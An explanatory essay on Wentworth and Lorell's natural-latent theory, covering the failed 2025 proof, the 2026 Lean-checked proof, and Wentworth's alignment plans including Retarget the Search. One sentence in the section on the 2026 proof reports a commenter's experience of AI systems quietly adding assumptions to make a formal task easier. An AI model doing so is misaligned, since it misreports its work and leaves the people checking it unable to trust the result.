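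In their version, the customer and bartender are both Solomonoff inductors, idealised learners that look for the shortest programs that reproduce their data. The observables are now strings x₁, …, xₙ, each describing one drink, and the length of the shortest program replaces entropy. Λ is a string that describes what the drinks have in common, and each drink has its own detail string for the rest. Mediation requires Λ and all the detail strings together to describe the whole collection almost as briefly as possible. Redundancy requires Λ and a single drink's detail string to describe that drink almost as briefly as possible, so Λ can't contain anything irrelevant to it. If both inductors find such a Λ, a short program can turn either inductor's Λ into the other's.

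Suppose there are eight drinks in three categories. Drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 share one natural latent, drinks 3 and 4 share another, and drinks 6 and 8 share a third. Drinks from different groups share no information. Both inductors will then find the same groups, because each can link every pair of drinks that share information and see which drinks are connected. When the customer points at drink 7, the bartender uses the first group's latent to make another.

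Real drinks in different categories have things in common, since they are all liquids in containers. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let the inductors take shared background knowledge into account first, and guessed that natural latents organise most of this knowledge too. They also assume that the customer and bartender already agree on what counts as an individual drink, which they call their most egregious simplification. The approach doesn't need the two to agree on a probability distribution, so it partly avoids the problem of tiny mixtures. But finding the shortest program is uncomputable, and its length depends on the programming language, so both inductors have to use the same language.

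A reviewer liked the result but wanted a rigorous example, or a proof that such latents exist in some realistic class of data. The reviewer also doubted that compression alone determines which categories people use, since people pay more attention to features that matter for their decisions. For example, a customer with a nut allergy has good reason to sort a bar's drinks differently from other customers.

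## The formal papers, the failed proof of 2025 and the new proof of 2026

By early 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had two definitions of a natural latent, a stochastic one that covered more systems and a deterministic one that gave stronger results. They chose the stochastic definition for their first formal paper, which they wrote for the proceedings of ILIAD, a conference on the theory of AI alignment.

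In that paper, dated 17 March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observables but may explain them with different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent can be expressed in terms of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. She has that guarantee if hers is a natural latent, with two qualifications.

The first is the 2023 assumption that the two latents are related only through the observables, which Wentworth and Lorell now call the "pesky" independent latents condition. Neither agent's model contains both latents, so the condition can't be checked within either model. Alice can always satisfy it by using a fresh random draw as her latent, as in 2023, but then the guarantee applies to that draw and not to her original latent.

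The second is that Bob can't reconstruct any irrelevant randomness in Alice's latent. Suppose her latent consists of whether a die is fair or loaded and the result of a private coin flip. If she has separate words for "loaded, heads" and "loaded, tails", Bob can't work out which one she would use.

In September 2025 Wentworth and Lorell called this paper "mediocre", mainly because an "ugly and confusing caveat" applied to everything in it. They had known that deterministic latents would avoid the problem, but worried that too few real systems have them. If every system with a good stochastic latent also had a good deterministic one, they could use the cleaner, deterministic definition without covering fewer systems.

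### The conjecture

On 21 April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that this is so. Suppose some Λ is a stochastic natural latent over X1 and X2, with each error at most ε. The conjecture is that there is then a deterministic natural latent, here written Γ, with

I(X1; X2 | Γ) ≤ Cε, H(Γ | X1) ≤ Cε and H(Γ | X2) ≤ Cε

where C is a modest number that is the same for every system.

They also had a practical reason to want this. The stochastic conditions treat X1, X2 and Λ alike, since each must make the other two nearly independent. Someone with a large dataset can therefore look for stochastic natural latents by searching for triples of variables with this property. A proof of the conjecture would mean that for every such triple there is a definite feature that two of the variables each nearly determine.

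The conjecture is easy to prove when the errors are zero. A value of X1 and a value of X2 are linked if they can occur together, and each connected group of linked values is a block. Exact redundancy means that linked values give the same probabilities for Λ, so all the values in a block give the same probabilities. If some value of Λ were possible in two blocks, then given that value, X1 could be in either block and so could X2. By mediation, X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so X1 could be in one block while X2 is in the other. But values from different blocks never occur together, so each value of Λ must belong to a single block. Inside a block, Λ carries no further information about the observables, so they are independent given the block alone. The block's label is therefore a natural latent, and each observable determines it.

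In the earlier example where each observable has a shared bit and a private bit, there are two blocks, one for each value of the shared bit. If Λ consists of the shared bit and the rainfall in Honolulu, the block label contains only the bit.

This argument fails if there is any error. If the two copies of the shared bit have a one-in-a-billion chance of differing, links connect all the values into a single block, whose label is constant and contains no information.

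A coin of unknown bias illustrates how large a "comparable" error might be. Suppose all biases are equally likely, let X1 and X2 be batches of 1,000 flips, and let Λ be a third batch of 1,000 flips of the same coin. The three batches are interchangeable, so the three stochastic errors are equal, at about 0.21 bits each and 0.62 bits in total. The third batch is not a deterministic latent, because the other two don't determine its exact sequence of heads and tails. To get a deterministic latent, we can divide the possible shares of heads into about 20 ranges, each about five standard errors wide, and use the range that X1's share falls into. X1 determines the range exactly, X2 leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it, and the mediation error is about 0.52 bits. The total is 1.24 bits, twice the total for the third batch.

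A second bounty, on 6 May, offered two more $500 prizes for a related problem about latents that each observable nearly determines on its own, whether or not they also explain the dependence between the observables. Wentworth and Lorell asked whether there is always a largest such latent, which contains all the others. With zero error, the block label works again, because a quantity that X1 and X2 each determine exactly can't change within a block. The later proofs deal only with the first conjecture.

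### The proof of August 2025

After about four months of work, mostly on this problem, Wentworth and Lorell announced that they had a proof. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, from August 2025, claims a value of 9 for C. The argument assumes that every combination of values has positive probability, and it has three steps.

The first step makes one redundancy condition exact by replacing Λ with a new latent Λ′ drawn from P(Λ | X2). The condition holds exactly because X1 gives no further information about Λ′ once X2 is known. An earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, stated a theorem that if Λ satisfied both redundancy conditions to within ε, Λ′ would satisfy the other one to within 9ε.

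The same theorem also seemed to take care of mediation. The new joint distribution is

P(X2) · P(X1 | X2) · P(Λ | X2)

and this formula is symmetric in X1 and Λ. We get the same distribution if we keep Λ and redraw X1 from X2. So the theorem also applies with X1 and Λ swapped, and then it bounds the mediation error, again by 9ε.

The second step is to look for a Pareto optimal latent that is at least as good as Λ′ on all three conditions. Pareto optimal means that none of the latent's errors can be reduced without increasing another. Since the new latent is at least as good as Λ′, one of its redundancy conditions still holds exactly. Using calculus, Wentworth and Lorell found that if two values of the latent can both occur with the same value of X2, both values imply exactly the same probabilities for X1.

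In the third step they merge any two such values into one. This is a coarse-graining, like treating two shades of red as a single colour. It makes none of the errors worse, because the merged values had the same implications for X1 anyway. After all the merging, each value of X2 goes with only one value of the latent, so X2 determines the latent, which we can now call Γ. The stochastic and deterministic errors then coincide:

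H(Γ | X1) = I(Γ; X2 | X1) ≤ 9ε

The final errors are at most 9ε for X1, zero for X2 and 9ε for mediation.

A commenter illustrated the result with the example of a bathroom, where the temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Suppose that the mirror and the skin are independent given the temperature, and that either one reveals as much about the temperature as both together. Neither reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature is only a stochastic latent. The deterministic latent would be roughly whether the temperature makes the mirror fog. Another commenter added that this works only if the mirror fogs at about the same temperatures that give people goose pimples. The proof doesn't give a way to construct the merged latent, since its second step shows only that a Pareto-optimal latent exists.

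Another reader asked how they had thought of using Pareto optimality. They replied that optimal latents have the structure the proof needed only when one redundancy condition holds exactly. The whole proof therefore depended on resampling.

Wentworth and Lorell expected the theorem to underlie nearly all their later work on natural latents. They planned to mostly abandon the stochastic definition and began by rewriting the ILIAD paper. One commenter was relieved, because the long run of earlier results had looked to them like work on the foundations with no progress on the core ideas.

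### The translation theorem

The rewritten paper came out in early September 2025. Wentworth and Lorell keep the agents Alice and Bob but now use deterministic latents. The agents only have to agree on the probabilities of two observables, X1 and X2, and on how to separate them. Each agent's latent must also mediate between X1 and X2.

Alice wants to guarantee that her latent Λᴬ is a function of Bob's latent Λᴮ, whichever mediator Bob uses. By the translation theorem, she can guarantee this if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

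One direction follows from the earlier result (the paper's Theorem 1) that a mediator determines any redundant latent. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors, so if all three are zero, Bob can calculate Alice's latent from his own. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter proof that uses information theory instead of diagrams, although the diagrams are more useful for working with causal structure.

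For the other direction, Alice has to allow for every mediator Bob might choose. X1 and X2 are themselves mediators, so each must determine Alice's latent Λᴬ, which is the redundancy condition. Λᴬ was already a mediator, so it is a natural latent.

The approximate version loses only a factor of two. If Alice can guarantee that every exact mediator leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about her latent, then X1 and X2 each leave at most δ bits, so her latent is natural with a redundancy error of δ. Given that error, Theorem 1 provides a guarantee of 2δ.

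The paper's worked example is the coin of unknown bias described earlier, which Carol flips in two batches of 1,000. Every bias is equally likely, so a batch is equally likely to contain any number of heads from 0 to 1,000. After Carol sees the second batch, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the first batch's majority result, which a short script can calculate because there are only 1,001² pairs of head counts. The two majorities differ only about 1.8% of the time, nearly always because the coin is close to fair.

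If Alice's latent is the majority result of the first batch, Bob's uncertainty about it is therefore at most 0.058 bits. Alice can't guarantee a lower limit, because Bob might use the second batch as his latent, and his uncertainty would then be exactly 0.058 bits. Longer batches would lower the limit, to about 0.006 bits with 100,000 flips in each.

Carol's majority result is also an example of a latent that is translatable but not natural. It leaves most of the dependence between the batches unexplained, so it isn't a mediator, yet anyone whose latent is a mediator can nearly work it out. Wentworth and Lorell describe the natural latent conditions as the most general ones that guarantee translation, which is correct for latents that have to be mediators, as the theorem assumes. Redundancy is enough if Alice only wants Bob to understand her, but she also needs mediation if she wants her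 latent to contain everything the two observables have in common.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to choose concepts that will survive in future theories. A scientist can check that a concept is natural over two parts of the world without knowing what theory will replace the current one. The concept will carry over if the new theory makes the same predictions about those two parts and its own latents explain the dependence between them. But new theories usually replace old ones because they make different predictions. General relativity, for instance, predicts a slightly different orbit for Mercury than Newton's theory does. The theorem therefore guarantees that an old concept will carry over only for observations where the two theories make the same predictions. The problem of tiny mixtures from 2024 shows that this guarantee can fail badly even for observers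 who nearly agree.

The theorem also doesn't show that Alice will use a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell still argue for this informally, on the grounds that minds that have limited capacity or need to cope with missing inputs will tend to find natural latents useful.

### The flaw in the resampling step

When Wentworth and Lorell posted the paper on 4 September, they wrote that they could now use deterministic latents "without sacrificing generality" because they had recently proved the conjecture. They later added a note that the proof had a fatal flaw. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had found that the resampling theorem is false, and that no fixed multiple of ε bounds the error after a redraw.

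A small counterexample refutes it. Let X1 be a fair bit. X2 is always 1 when X1 is 1, and when X1 is 0, X2 is still 1 with a small probability r, as a false alarm. Λ is a rare signal that occurs with a small probability s when X1 is 1 and never when X1 is 0. Λ depends on X2 only through X1, so one redundancy error is zero. The other is only about 0.72rs bits, because false alarms make X2 only slightly less informative about Λ than X1 is.

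Now redraw Λ from X2. The new signal Λ′ can occur during a false alarm, when X1 is 0. Someone who knows that X1 is 0 and then sees the signal learns for certain that X2 is 1. They had given this a probability of r, so they learn log₂(1/r) bits. The redundancy error for X2 given X1, which used to be zero, is now about

½ · r · s · log₂(1/r)

This is larger than the original error by a factor of ln(1/r). The factor exceeds 9 when false alarms are rarer than about 1 in 8,000, and it grows without limit as they become rarer.

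The theorem assumes that every combination has positive probability, but that doesn't rule out this example, because we can give the missing combinations probabilities so small that the errors hardly change. Redrawing from X1 instead would work here, but both directions fail if we put two independent copies side by side and swap the roles of X1 and X2 in one of them. However, Λ is a poor mediator in this example, so it refutes only the resampling theorem, and the conjecture could still be true.

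Wentworth and Lorell tried to repair the step. They proved that forcing both redundancy conditions on a distribution, one after the other, changes it by at most the sum of the two original errors, measured by KL divergence. But the proof needed a bound on how well the new distribution satisfies the conditions, which this result does not provide. They also hoped to show that errors add up in a controlled way over many such steps. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general version of that idea, although the special case they needed still looked plausible.

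The flaw didn't affect either theorem in the September paper, because both start from latents that are already deterministic and neither proof uses resampling. Wentworth had published the main result, that a mediator determines a redundant latent, in July 2024, a year before the failed proof. But he and Lorell could no longer be sure that the theorems cover every system with a good stochastic latent.

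### Simple latents and small cases

Gillen and Harwood then looked for a correct proof. In a progress note in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood pointed out that any function of X1 and X2 is automatically redundant to some degree. Someone who knows X1 is missing only X2, so they can't be more uncertain about the function than about X2. The redundancy errors are therefore at most H(X2 | X1) and H(X1 | X2).

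*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, from 8 January 2026, considers three latents that are available for any pair of observables.

| Γ | Mediation error | H(Γ given X1) | H(Γ given X2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A constant | I(X1; X2) | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | H(X1 given X2) |
| A copy of X2 | 0 | H(X2 given X1) | 0 |

The constant is a good choice if the observables are nearly independent, and a copy is good if they nearly determine each other. So there is always a deterministic latent whose largest error is the smallest of the three nonzero entries in the table.

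For the two flips of a trick coin from the bag, the constant has a total error of 0.32 bits, which is lower than the total stochastic error of 0.42 bits for the coin's identity. If the coins instead land on their favoured side 94% of the time, the coin's identity has a total error of 0.36 bits, compared with 0.49 for the constant and 0.51 for a copy of either flip. No other function of the two flips does better than the constant, so the best deterministic latent has about 1.4 times the total error of the coin's identity.

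These three latents aren't enough to prove the conjecture in general. Suppose each observable has a million shared bits and a million private ones. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, but a constant or a copy has an error of a million bits. A general proof also needs latents that carry more information than a constant but less than a copy.

Gillen and Harwood also studied the case where both observables are binary. Lorell's numerical tests suggested that the sum of the three errors for the best deterministic latent is at most about 1.84 times the sum for the best stochastic one, and Gillen and Harwood found roughly the same number. This was good evidence that the conjecture is true with a small constant. But a numerical search can miss the worst case, and a commenter later produced a computer-checked proof that the constant must be at least 1.948.

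### The proof of August 2026

On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof. He had spent about a month trying out ways to use large language models, and had them write the proof in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now begins with a note that its proof was invalid and that a new one exists. The September 2025 paper's forum post still has an outdated note that describes the problem as open, as it was after Gillen and Harwood found the flaw.

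The new theorem covers any two observables with finitely many possible values, however many that is, and doesn't require every combination to be possible. There is a function Γ of X1 and X2 such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X1; X2 | Γ) + H(Γ | X1) + H(Γ | X2) ≤ C · [I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2)]

The same Γ works for every Λ. In Lorell's proof, C is 1,771, so if each stochastic error is at most ε, each deterministic error is at most 5,313ε. The 2025 proof had claimed a bound of 9ε.

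Lorell didn't write the proof out in ordinary prose. He said a prose version would not be "suitable for even impolite human company". Another commenter asked why such a simple statement was so hard to prove. Lorell had no idea, but hoped a simpler proof would explain it.

Readers had good reason to be careful, because hardly anyone had read the proof, and Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it proves the intended statement. One commenter had seen AI systems quietly add assumptions to make a task easier. Before Lorell's announcement, this commenter had written their own formal version of the conjecture without AI. They connected Lorell's proof to it with a small amount of extra code, then ran the result through a stricter checking tool. Another reader checked the main definitions and thought they were correct. An error in the statement now seems unlikely, because two people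 would have had to make it separately.

Other people soon lowered C to 698 and then to 96, again with a lot of help from AI models. One of them also reported a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. The proof covers both the strong form of redundancy, where any single observable is enough, and the weak form, where the remaining observables are still enough after any one is dropped.

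The same contributor disliked that the theorem adds the three errors together. They wanted Γ to have a mediation error no higher than Λ's, with a separate bound on redundancy. Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a counterexample using two flips of a trick coin. Suppose Λ reveals the first flip 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 1% lower than that of a constant, and its redundancy errors add up to only 0.0068 bits. This rules out a constant Γ, because its mediation error is slightly too high. But any other function of the two flips has redundancy errors of at least 0.68 bits, a hundred times as much, and making Λ blank more often raises this ratio without limit. A stochastic latent can give a little information by occasionally revealing something, which a function of the flips can't do. So any correct version of the theorem has to let Γ be slightly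 worse on one condition in exchange for being much better on another.

The size of C matters in practice. In the example with three batches of 1,000 flips, the third batch is a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.62 bits. With a C of 1771, the theorem guarantees a Γ with a total error of at most about 1,100 bits. But X1 and X2 share only 3.9 bits of information, so a constant has an error of only 3.9 bits. With a C of 96, the bound is 60 bits, which is still useless. Shared information grows by only half a bit each time the batches double in length, so they would need around 10³⁶ flips each before the theorem guaranteed a better latent than a constant. The gas example has the same problem, since by a similar estimate two chunks of 10²³ molecules share something like 40 bits of information about their temperature.

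The theorem is more informative about systems where the stochastic errors are tiny, such as long batches of rolls of a die that is either fair or heavily loaded, but in those systems the deterministic latent is usually obvious. If C were 2, the theorem would guarantee a total error of about 1.24 bits for the batches of coin flips, which is what the 20 ranges achieve. Lorell expects the true value of C to be between 2 and 5, and his first priority is to get closer to it. He would also like a constructive proof, because the current one doesn't give a practical way to find Γ.

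In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell expected to build nearly everything on the theorem. However, the contributor who extended it to more observables enjoyed the challenge but didn't think the problem was particularly important for the agenda compared with "lots of other stuff".

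## People, funding and the changing aims

Wentworth published nearly all of the theory alone until 2023. Lorell had contributed ideas by May of that year, and the two were writing together by December. A year later, Wentworth estimated that working with Lorell had made him about three times as productive. Lorell's 2026 proof and the improvements to it involved more people than any earlier result on natural latents.

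Most of the other people involved were not their co-authors. Chan, Lang, Jenner and Soares reviewed the theory in 2023, and Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in the 2025 proof. Harwood had already written about the agenda in his November 2024 LessWrong essay, *Abstractions are not Natural*. Other independent researchers developed their own theories, including Thane Ruthenis, who published a four-part series on world models in September 2025.

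Wentworth also spent part of 2022 training new alignment researchers, mostly in MATS, a programme that pairs them with mentors. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) he estimated, from his own impression, that his version of the programme saved participants at least three years by getting them past the same few bad ideas that everyone starts with. He hoped to hand most of the training to others in 2023.

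The research group Dovetail also works on the subject. *Convergence of abstractions*, a page on its work, lists an algorithmic theory of abstractions among the group's research directions and recommends the 2023 review as an overview of Wentworth's agenda. Dovetail gives more attention to disagreement than Wentworth does. People mostly share concepts like "cat" and "pain", but they disagree about whether a colour is blue or green, or how "freedom" applies to a particular case. The group wants to know when such a disagreement comes from a mistake and when it comes from different goals.

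### Money

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, gave Wentworth $35,000 in 2021 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) report covers 27 grants totaling $1,650,795, so his was a little over half the average size. The fund paid him on 2 April, four days before he announced the project. By September he had gone back to theory, and the project did not establish that year whether the hypothesis was true.

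The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending a large source of money for AI safety. Wentworth answered "Basically no" when a commenter on *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022) asked whether this had changed his expectations about paying for computing power later.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds speculative research, paid for Harwood's part in the work of 2025 and 2026. Wentworth and Lorell have also offered prizes themselves, but those mentioned in earlier sections total only $2,000.

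### Five plans

Wentworth has published a plan for AI alignment near the end of every year since 2021. He followed *The Plan* (2021) with an update in 2022, *The Plan − 2023 Version*, another update on 31 December 2024, and *The Plan − 2025 Update* on 31 December 2025. In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas.

| Date | End goal | Main bottleneck | Time and odds |
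| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2021 | An AI that learns human values and optimises for them | Confusion about agency, starting with abstraction | Median of 10–15 years until AGI; better than a 50% chance that the plan works in time |
| December 2022 | Human values in the long run; for early systems, whichever good target the AI's own concepts can express | Abstraction, and making the theory work in practice | About 7 more years to finish, by gut feeling; 20–30% on AGI in about 5 years |
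| December 2023 | Find a good target among the AI's concepts and redirect its search process to it | Natural abstraction | About 10% that ordinary training on human feedback is enough, a figure from 2020 |
| December 2024 | The same | Making the theory work in practice, with fewer outside contributors than he had hoped | 2–3 years or about 10 until AI can improve itself; under 50% for a good outcome |
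| December 2025 | The same | The next mathematical step after natural latents | No new figures |

The 2021 plan began with questions that Wentworth thought nobody knew how to approach, such as whether an E. coli cell has a world model or a goal, and how to tell whether one agent is trying to help another. Another was how to calculate what a person wants, given an atom-by-atom scan of the person and their surroundings and unlimited computing power. He thought abstraction was an obstacle to answering most such questions, so he planned to work on it first, and then on selection theorems.

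He argued that engineers couldn't solve alignment by trial and error, because they didn't yet understand it well enough to recognise an improvement. He compared this to trying to reach the moon by repeatedly increasing a glider's range. If he learned that AGI was 18 to 24 months away, he would stop developing theory and build something from what existed. Until then, he thought improving the theory was the most valuable thing he could do.

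MIRI had made slow progress on the theory of agency for years, so Wentworth had to explain why he expected to go faster. He thought MIRI had concentrated too much on designing a safe AI and too little on understanding agents in general. For example, MIRI had modelled agents that copy themselves as systems that prove theorems about their successors. Wentworth saw the same problem as a starting point for a theory of evolution, because one could add small errors to a model of exact copying and compare the result with real organisms. He expected the general theory to be easier to find because biology, economics and machine learning provide so much data about it.

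His optimism also relied on other people. He expected the field to agree on which questions to ask and which tools to use within about five years, after which progress would speed up. He hoped that efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions would be ready in the first half of 2022, and that engineers would then apply them to neural networks while he worked on something else.

### From learning values to Retarget the Search

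The first change to the end goal concerned **corrigibility**, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Wentworth had mostly ignored corrigibility because the usual lists of requirements seemed to him a collection of unrelated tricks, and MIRI had found that its formal versions of the idea conflicted with maximising expected utility. He also thought that an AI with human values would be fairly corrigible anyway, since people want AI to be corrigible.

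In a 2022 conversation, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, reversed this last argument, saying that if corrigibility is part of what people value, anyone who wants to describe human values mathematically has to describe corrigibility too. Wentworth also found an older argument by Yudkowsky that corrigibility might have a simple core. An AI that knows it may make mistakes would want any AI it builds to accept corrections, and so would aliens building an AI. A commenter on the 2022 update called this circular, because if corrigibility isn't a natural concept, AIs won't use it when they build other AIs, so there will be no such examples to make it natural.

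Wentworth wasn't sure that corrigibility was a coherent concept either. He concluded that he shouldn't choose an alignment target in advance. The candidates included human values, corrigibility, doing what the user means and imitating a human, and he now thought the main question was which of them an AI could easily express in its own concepts. Answering that would mostly require looking inside the AI. His daily work stayed the same because every target seemed to need a theory of abstraction.

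By August 2022 he had described what to do with the answer. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* argues that if researchers had excellent interpretability tools, they could skip complicated training schemes and set the AI's goal directly. The method, called **Retarget the Search**, has three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of the target, for example what the user intends.
2. Find the process inside the AI that searches for plans.
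3. Rewire that process so that it searches for ways to achieve the target.

A satnav is a simple case of a search that can be retargeted. It uses the same procedure for every journey, and the driver only has to enter a new destination. Wentworth assumes that advanced AI will develop a similar procedure in training, one that can pursue any goal. He also assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, so that the AI has a usable concept of the target.

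If both assumptions hold, the method removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that training produces an AI with a different goal from the one its developers specified. Developers still have to choose a good goal, which is the outer alignment problem. Wentworth thought they would probably have to write the target by combining several of the AI's concepts, since no single concept was likely to match it. They would also have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, before a badly aimed AI became dangerous. Even then, he didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

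He offered some reassurance about the assumptions. If the AI has no concepts that people can recognise, most other uses of interpretability fail too. If it has no general search process, it may not be very dangerous. The second point is speculative, since an AI with many specialised skills might still do a great deal of harm.

One commenter preferred the complicated schemes because they still work to some extent with poor tools. In a debate between two AIs, for instance, one might point to a few neurons as evidence that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, which would help a human judge who understood nothing else about the network. Retarget the Search helps only once people have a fairly complete understanding of two parts of the AI. The commenter also doubted that the AI systems that matter would contain the kind of search process it requires.

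In a long exchange under the 2025 update, commenters discussed whether the idea applies to people. They considered someone who will spend 50 years alone on an island with everything they need, and asked whether a small edit to that person's brain at the start could make them spend much of the time on one particular problem in number theory. One commenter, who thought this might be possible, argued that whatever does the planning in a human brain must accept new goals all the time, because people can easily make plans for goals they don't have and solve hard problems by turning them into easier ones.

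The sceptic accepted this for ten minutes of work. But over years, the person will ask why they are working on the problem and whether something else would be more interesting. An editor can't just remove these questions, because the same curiosity leads the person to the special cases and related problems needed for solving a hard one. False memories of a promised reward wouldn't help much either, because they would work only if a real reward, with a reliable way to check the answer, would also work, and then nobody would need the edit. After several hours of thought, the sceptic was somewhat more hopeful about well-defined research problems but still considered human values a much harder target.

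This seems to me the more serious objection to the method, because the evidence for a search that accepts new goals comes from short tasks, while the plan needs a goal that stays in place as the AI learns and changes.

One commenter argued that an AI would need an indirect target, such as "what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer", because the way people's values develop as they learn and reflect depends on the details of human minds. The commenter thought an AI was unlikely to form that concept unless someone taught it. Another commenter replied that an AI built like a human mind would be more likely to have the right concepts, but its developers would find them no easier to locate.

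### Why abstraction stayed first

By 2023 Wentworth was describing Retarget the Search as one path among many. He tried to work on robust bottlenecks, problems that block a wide range of plans. For example, someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 couldn't have known which design would succeed, but they would have needed good ways to make prototypes and measure electric fields for any of them.

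*The Plan − 2023 Version* explains why Wentworth counted abstraction as a bottleneck for interpretability. Researchers usually begin by choosing a unit, such as a single neuron or a direction in the network's activity, and then ask what each unit represents. Many units respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this is because researchers have divided the network in the wrong places, though people often conclude that networks are hopelessly complicated. He wanted a theory that would identify the right units from the network and its training environment. It would also have to describe the things in the world that those units represent, because interpreting a network means matching the two.

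The 2023 plan also describes a more direct approach he had tried a few years earlier, when he applied his test for an embedded Naive Bayes model to a published set of equations for how E. coli finds food. The calculation was extremely unstable because the equations left the model badly underdetermined. He concluded that the definitions usually used to find an agent in the world and read off its goals leave out constraints that people rely on without noticing. One likely constraint is that the variables in an agent's world model should correspond to real things around it, which again requires a theory of abstraction.

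He didn't think the concepts had to be exact. Let U be what people want and V the AI's version of it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If x is the best option according to V and y is the best according to U, then

U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε

If the measure an AI optimizes is never off by more than ε, the AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The difficulty is meeting that condition for every possible choice. Wentworth's example of failure is the Soviet nail factory that had to meet a target for the number of nails and produced huge numbers of useless tiny ones. The number of nails was a reasonable measure only while the factory made ordinary nails.

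A commenter had raised this problem about natural abstractions the year before. An AI might learn the concept of a tree perfectly well, yet safety could depend on an odd case, such as whether a palm counts as one. Wentworth answered that a concept is a cluster of similar things, which is better described by its average and spread than by a definition with sharp edges. The commenter replied that the average and spread would still vary a little with the training data, and that a large cluster has many borderline cases, where the commenter expected most of the danger. The theory of natural latents doesn't settle this, because it averages errors over what usually happens, while the argument above needs a bound that holds in every situation the AI might encounter.

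Wentworth hoped the research would produce a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures inside any trained or evolved system come to match natural abstractions in its environment. Researchers could then build what he called a pragmascope. They would train a network on some environment, use the theorem to find those structures in the network, and translate them into a form people can read. The pragmascope is a version of his 2021 abstraction thermometer that uses a neural network as the sensor.

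### How the forecasts held up

Wentworth's private estimate was more optimistic than the odds he published in 2021. He expected the work to take eight years, with about three for the core theory of agency and five for making it work in practice, with some overlap. In December 2022 he thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead. Theory had gone faster than he expected and practice a little slower, which he recognised as a possible sign that the theory was becoming disconnected from reality.

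In that assessment, he wrote that he finally had a satisfying proof of the maximum-entropy form and that his next step was to implement the algorithms it implied. Less than four months later, he told the 2023 reviewers that the form was probably wrong as stated. The algorithms he had hoped to have by mid-2022 hadn't appeared either.

Wentworth was also encouraged that other researchers seemed to be converging on the same problem. By early 2022, he thought that he and the theorists Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant were all working on roughly the same question about abstraction. When a commenter couldn't see this in Garrabrant's posts, he replied that Garrabrant hadn't published much about it. Wentworth gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would be working mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

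Wentworth didn't expect to persuade the big AI companies to follow a plan. He thought a plan should include only what the planner can do and what other people are likely to do anyway. He believed large organisations mostly follow fashionable ideas, so he hoped to influence those ideas by publicising good research and training people. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up on the field agreeing on a common approach. He expected to do more of the work himself with Lorell, and he lowered his odds of a good outcome to below 50%.

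The attempt to put natural latents into practice had gone badly too. For three or four months in late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell tried to build an image editor. They looked for natural latents inside an existing image-generating network, hoping that users could change these to make edits that matched human concepts. They tried the quickest and crudest method at every stage. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned so little from it that they came to regard the project as a major mistake. Several weeks of work on a fluid simulator that was supposed to find its own summary variables also produced nothing notable.

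A reader asked how this fitted with the image experiment that had worked "quite well" in 2022. Wentworth explained that the earlier network was a small one trained on handwritten digits, and that the results were about equally good both times. In 2022 he had been satisfied if an edit moved anything in a natural way, but by 2024 he wanted an edit to move one person's head, so the earlier success was weaker evidence than it had sounded.

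Wentworth still preferred image networks to language models because he cares about physical people and dogs, and a statistical link between the words "human" and "dog" does not show how those words relate to actual people and dogs. An interpretability researcher objected that networks probably learn by much the same general laws from text and images. That is a good reason to study language models for understanding how networks learn, but Wentworth wanted to use the networks to learn about the world.

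He thought reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 and o3 might be able to improve themselves without human help within two or three years, in which case people would have to hand much of the alignment research to AI. He thought it more likely that the excitement about these models was overblown and that about ten years remained. He and Lorell estimated that they would need to become another three or four times as productive to feel basically on track.

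### Territory first and mind first

Wentworth and Lorell kept publishing on natural latents in 2025, but Wentworth wrote at the end of the year that these were no longer their main focus. He called natural latents a "major foothold" and perhaps the only rigorous one so far. They were now looking for the next foothold and didn't know what it would be. Under his private 2021 schedule, the core theory of agency should have been more or less complete about a year earlier.

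He divided the remaining work into two lines he had outlined in 2023. **Territory-first** research looks for properties of physical systems that make certain summaries the best ones for any observer. The main example is a gas in a box. The Telephone Theorem and natural latents both belong to this line. **Mind-first** research involves training several kinds of network on images or video of the physical world, comparing how they represent it, and working back to the natural abstractions.

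Wentworth thought the territory-first work had made some progress on how to divide a summary into separate concepts, the problem that the 2023 reviewers illustrated with the gear's speed and temperature. The idea is to look for parts of the summary that are natural across different chunks of the system. In the 2024 example, the two pistons share a pressure but not a temperature, which gives a reason to treat pressure and temperature as separate concepts. This works only when the chunks share one quantity and not the other.

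He listed four open problems on this side:

- Why do so many technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by lines, as in circuit diagrams? If this format suits every high-level description, there should be a proof.
- Natural latents specify which information a summary must contain, but not how to represent it.
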